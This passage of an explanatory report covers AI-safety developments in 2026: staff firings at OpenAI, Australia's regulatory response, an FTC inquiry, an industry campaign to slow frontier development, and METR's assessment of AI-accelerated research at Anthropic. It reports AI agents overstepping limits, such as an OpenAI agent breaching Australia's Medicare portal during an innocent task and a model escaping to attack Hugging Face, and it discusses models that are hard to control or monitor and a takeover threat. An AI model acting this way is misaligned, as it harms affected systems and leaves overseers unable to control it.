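| Anthropic cuts live internet access from all internal evaluations | By 9 October | Its own review |

The companies mostly changed training after their staff or software found something, and changed disclosure after outsiders complained. OpenAI's apology to Australia on 28 September listed the new training pause among the company's improvements, but OpenAI had begun the pause three days before Albanese spoke publicly, because a different model had escaped.

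This division is less clean than it looks in the table. OpenAI announced its first pause after four weeks of bad publicity, which gave executives who might otherwise have overruled their staff a reason to agree. The evidence for Anthropic's early measures comes from its own post, written when it needed to look careful. METR's investigation may confirm or correct that account.

Outside influence prompted internal reviews at both companies. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own files within two days, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review it started after the Hugging Face incident. A company that reads about a rival's failure can look for the same fault in its own work without conceding anything to a regulator, and it has a strong interest in finding the fault before a journalist does.

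### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers it had relied on heavily that summer. Korbak was its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni worked with other developers on keeping models' reasoning readable, so that staff can tell what an agent is planning. Wang had publicly supported the campaign for the industry to slow down.

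OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In their full statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they also said that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that the company does not discuss individual cases. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

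The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets, which he denies. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang warned colleagues that they "could be next, without being told why", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

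OpenAI has a reasonable case in principle. A developer that gives outside evaluators access needs its staff to respect limits on what they share, or executives will stop inviting evaluators. There is also some evidence that the company tolerated dissent. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, records that Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he was allowed to say so. He kept his job at the time. However, OpenAI has not revealed, even in general terms, which rule each of the three broke. thezvi, who sympathises with the researchers, reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed them, while OpenAI's own staff did not comment. The staff's silence is weak evidence either way, because they might have kept quiet out of fear or out of respect for their former colleagues' privacy.

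Both accounts of the METR conversations could be true. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, but he may have told it something that OpenAI had not cleared. Anthropic's September agreement with METR addresses this problem by letting METR interview employees and permitting them to share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks (Anthropic). An Anthropic researcher can therefore point to the agreement if a manager objects. At OpenAI, the terms on which staff may talk to outside assessors will matter more than how many assessors the company hires. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with assessors and remained committed to placing them inside the company.

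Whatever the three did, the remaining staff cannot tell what would get them dismissed, and a nervous researcher is safest saying less to evaluators. California's special whistleblower protection does not cover what researchers tell evaluators.

OpenAI also lost David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports. Digital Market Reports wrote that he had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Nobody disputes that Robinson resigned, but his charge about the culture is too broad for an outsider to check. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned in September.

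### Australia's response

Albanese called the Medicare breach "unacceptable" and set up a task force to examine it, including why government systems had missed it (Jose and Thomas 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). The task force also considered whether OpenAI had committed a crime, since Australian law forbids computer intrusion. Government sources thought it unlikely that the company had, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge who studies existential risk, argued that governments should enforce existing laws before writing new ones. A prosecutor would face the difficult question of who intended the intrusion, because OpenAI had given the model an innocent task.

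On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, reports that Australia will create an AI safety regulator that can impose large fines. Developers will have to report serious incidents quickly, publish their safety plans and let outside experts test their systems. The government had earlier said it would introduce a bill by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027, so these requirements are not yet binding. There is no public sign of a penalty for OpenAI.

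Within two weeks of Australia going public, OpenAI nevertheless apologised, sent a senior executive to Australia (Altman declined to appear), and changed how it notifies governments. Kwon also said the company would support mandatory reporting. Australia had weak leverage because it had little to withhold from OpenAI and wants American AI companies to invest there. But its demand was easy to meet, and the government could easily check whether and when a notice had arrived. The regime model predicts this kind of concession. Whether Australia can also change how OpenAI trains its models will depend on the regulator and on how much its testers are allowed to see.

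### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission can act under consumer protection law against companies that make deceptive public claims. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry that began in the summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

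The commission has announced no result. Unlike Australia, it can compel people to answer. With internal messages and sworn testimony, it could establish, for instance, whether Altman knew about the Medicare breach when he met Marles.

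## The 2026 campaign to slow frontier development

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of making better ones. Within four months, chief executives and members of Congress had also taken up the idea of slowing AI development, though they did not all want the same thing.

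### From a staff letter to the chief executives

That evening the list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to the copy in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). By 2 August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026). The signatories wanted the ability to slow development later, not a pause, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, The Decoder explained.

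Staff at Anthropic were much more likely to sign than staff at OpenAI or Google. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) relays a count of signatures as a share of each company's employees on LinkedIn, which was 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. The share among researchers was probably higher, since LinkedIn also counts sales and office staff, and thezvi thought well-known researchers had signed in much larger proportions.

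Senior leaders also signed the letter, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In June Amodei had already called for mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattack and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident, Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported.

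Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September with a post on X calling for a pause. He accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", as Rosenbacke and colleagues record. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and stayed at the company, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over similar fears in 2024, told the Associated Press that he had advised Coxon before the resignation (Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*).

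Days later, on 12 September, Amodei called for slower progress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that a swarm of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He also explains that he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, so nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. He thinks current models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

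Altman agreed the same day. Musk wrote "Dario is right" without committing to anything. Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work.

Coxon's resignation probably affected the timing and the size of the audience more than the executives' views. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* credits the resignation with making safety a mainstream concern, whereas a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit credits Amodei's essay. The resignation and the essay came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. On 15 September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, so those talks probably began before Coxon resigned.

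### Why companies listen to researchers

Few people can improve a state-of-the-art model, and training someone to do it takes years. *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary, quotes an AI technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build such a model. Some earned $5 million a year or more. The commentary, written by a venture capitalist, argues that this scarcity gives researchers unusual influence over their employers, but concedes that executives control the budgets and that people who resign are often replaced by others with similar ideas.

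In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He names no company or practice, so outsiders can't check this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the idea but warns that candidates may name a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give its competitors a false picture of what recruits want.

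The signatories of the July letter used little of this power. When 97% of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in November 2023, they got Altman back within days. In 2026, about 4% of staff at the three companies signed the letter, which was a request to the government and contained no threat.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Its advice is nearly the opposite of Amodei's strategy, which depends on careful people joining the more careful company. The companies would have to slow down if many hard-to-replace researchers left at once, but they mostly lose their internal critics when people leave one at a time, as the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

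Researchers may also lose bargaining power. AI already does part of their work, and a company that needs fewer researchers has less reason to fear losing them.

### METR's findings inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

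The estimate relies mainly on an index of benchmark scores that Anthropic uses. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with much uncertainty. Researchers mostly used models as assistants, not as replacements. In informal polls, staff guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

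METR also listed reasons why the doubling could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. But further automation could speed up progress more. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and was not confident.

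Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions included the analysis of possible obstacles. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could become "a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

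His second reason is plausible, since a description of what speeds up research would be useful to any competitor. But only Anthropic and METR can judge whether each deletion served that purpose. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations but does take free access to models from the companies it studies. METR was willing to contradict Anthropic, finding that the company's public risk report of August "overall understates the level of acceleration". In May, METR (2026) had also concluded that the February report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey.

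Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading the new findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic wrote in its amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

Anthropic was therefore moving about twice as fast as before while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. This is partly unsurprising because the essay came a month into the assessment, and a training run can't be redirected in a week. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the speed-up came from unreleased internal models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October.

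On 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Its own research illustrates this, because an unreleased model can still help build the next one.

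### What the companies gave up

Amodei announced most of Anthropic's measures in his second essay on 30 November. The table lists them alongside OpenAI's main steps. The judgements in the last two columns are rough.

| Step | Slows research? | Delays sales? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves its next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January | Yes | Later, if the model slips |
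| Anthropic waits 14 days before a new model may help build its successors | A little | No |
| Anthropic moves over 100 more staff to safety and security | Yes, by an unknown amount | Possibly |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | No | Yes |
| OpenAI cancels the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No | Yes |
| OpenAI spends about 20% more computing power on the training and tests it monitors | Yes | No |

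Mathur points out in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January. The staff who moved included senior technical leaders, and Anthropic reports that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. In February the company had dropped its promise to pause, partly because competitors would not stop. It evidently found a short delay that it can end at any time easier to accept than a binding promise.

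The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. If a company finished a new model every six weeks, roughly Anthropic's recent rate, and needed each model to build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by a third, from 42 to 56 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would more than double it, to between 102 and 132 days. The real effects would be smaller, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

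The companies have restricted releases unevenly. Anthropic held back Mythos on safety grounds, then released a version of it four days before filing for its share offering, according to The Next Web. Google's two-week wait before opening Gemini 4 Argon to subscribers may have had ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's release but launched GPT-6 Astra the same month, although its own tests had shown that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic had also kept updating Mythos and Fable in the months before its pause, according to Scripps News.

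thezvi called the promise to give evaluators employee-level access an excellent commitment, but reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving them everything an employee sees, because of the trade secrets involved. Conrad Stosz, who used to run the US government's AI testing centre and now works for an evaluator, told the Associated Press that it was "a little ambiguous what embedded evaluators means".

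### The forces on the other side

Investors were the most obvious source of pressure for speed. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on 19 November, the largest share offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Its value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion. Within days the shares dipped below the $83 offer price. On the morning of Amodei's second essay they were up about 8%, at $98.85. Investors therefore did not visibly punish the delay, although one morning's trading is very weak evidence.

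Technology stocks were falling at the time. Reuters called 5 November their darkest day in a year and reported that investors were worried about financing and about the returns on AI spending. Falling share prices make new capital more expensive, and a company with Anthropic's computing commitments then needs revenue sooner.

Chinese developers add to the pressure by giving away the weights of their models, so customers can run them cheaply without a subscription. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate from Mozilla that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a third of that lead. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, in which case the delay would use up at most a quarter of it. The Chinese state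 newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". In his November essay, however, Amodei welcomed a hotline the White House had set up with China for reporting AI incidents.

Competition law limits what the companies can agree to. Rivals that jointly decide to release better products more slowly look much like a cartel, whatever their reasons. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and that the companies' proposals sounded like "moat digging". Lehane thought OpenAI needed no exemption to work with competitors on safety, while Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about risks such as loss of control and biological threats.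 It would let companies warn one another, but it is not clear that it would let them agree on a pace of development.

President Trump belittled the campaign two days after Amodei's first essay, and his adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The White House later reached an agreement with several developers, including Anthropic, under which they police themselves. Amodei says the agreement recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. It gives the companies some political cover for being careful but does not legally require their rivals to be.

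### Three federal bills and Anthropic's draft

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals, which the AI policy newsletter Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and in that time Anthropic, at its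 recent pace, would make as much progress as it used to make in three years.

Anthropic had been privately circulating a bill of its own, and Wiblin attacked it after the text leaked. Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary would have to sign a detailed case to stop a company from training a model, and persuade one federal court in Washington that the danger was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. Any order to stop training would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove everything again to renew it. Wiblin doubted that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction the following year would clearly qualify.

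The draft would also have stopped states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, which would have undone most of the laws in California and New York. It listed halting a dangerous model among the state powers to be removed, but the leaked text did not connect that clause to the part that overrides state law, so the clause's effect was unclear.

Wiblin accepted that Anthropic had good reason not to give the Trump administration wide discretion, given how officials had treated it over the Pentagon contract. He proposed letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court, so that one hostile or indifferent official could not block every attempt. This would keep the high standard of proof that protects companies from political harassment.

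Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence. Amodei admitted that the company could have handled the matter better, but treated it mainly as a failure of communication. Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws so that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches. Wiblin replied that states still could not halt a model themselves.

Amodei's November essay comes closer to Wiblin's position. He wants regulators to be able to block internal training as well as commercial releases. He writes that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further "in most areas", which leaves open whether they could halt a model.

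### Does the campaign protect the leading companies?

Like Ferguson, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, suspects a commercial motive. He told the Associated Press that the companies were building a wall around themselves and "using the safety as the reason". Amodei gave this suspicion some support in September, when he wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that slows every leading company equally also keeps them in the same order.

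The best evidence for the charge is the text of Anthropic's draft, which would have made the company hard to stop and excluded the states most willing to regulate it. Stosz also noted that the companies were proposing to choose their own evaluators rather than asking for more oversight from the government's existing testing centre. He now works for one of those evaluators, so he might have been expected to welcome the proposal.

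Other evidence fits the charge poorly. Amodei has asked for regulation since at least 2023, long before the share offering. The 267 people who signed the July letter anonymously gained no publicity from it, and Coxon gave up a job. Delaying a model gives competitors more time, including Chinese ones that no American law can slow down. NDTV Profit reported in a September headline that OpenAI had put the brakes on a 2026 share offering as Altman raised the alarm, which would be inconsistent with using fear to sell shares.

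Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, thinks the companies have both safety concerns and "some commercial anxiety". That seems right, but their proposals could make models safer or shut out newcomers whatever their motives. It matters more who can stop a model under each rule and whether the rule applies to the company that proposed it.

Kokotajlo's complaint is nearly the reverse of Ferguson's. He thinks the executives' talk is a way to "dissipate and redirect" public anger that might otherwise have produced stricter measures. Coxon had asked for a pause, and within days the most prominent proposal was Amodei's, which rules out a pause. But without the executives' support, Congress might have had no serious bills to consider, because Trump opposed regulation and both parties had done little for years.

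The SAFE AI Act would be a better test of the companies' motives than anything they have said. An established company that wanted only protection from smaller rivals would support licences and approvals, but resist liability for its own models and outside limits on how fast it develops them. Amodei has endorsed limits on the pace of development in general terms and accepts liability when a company has failed to take reasonable care. However, Anthropic's leaked draft would have made it hard for the government to stop even one training run.
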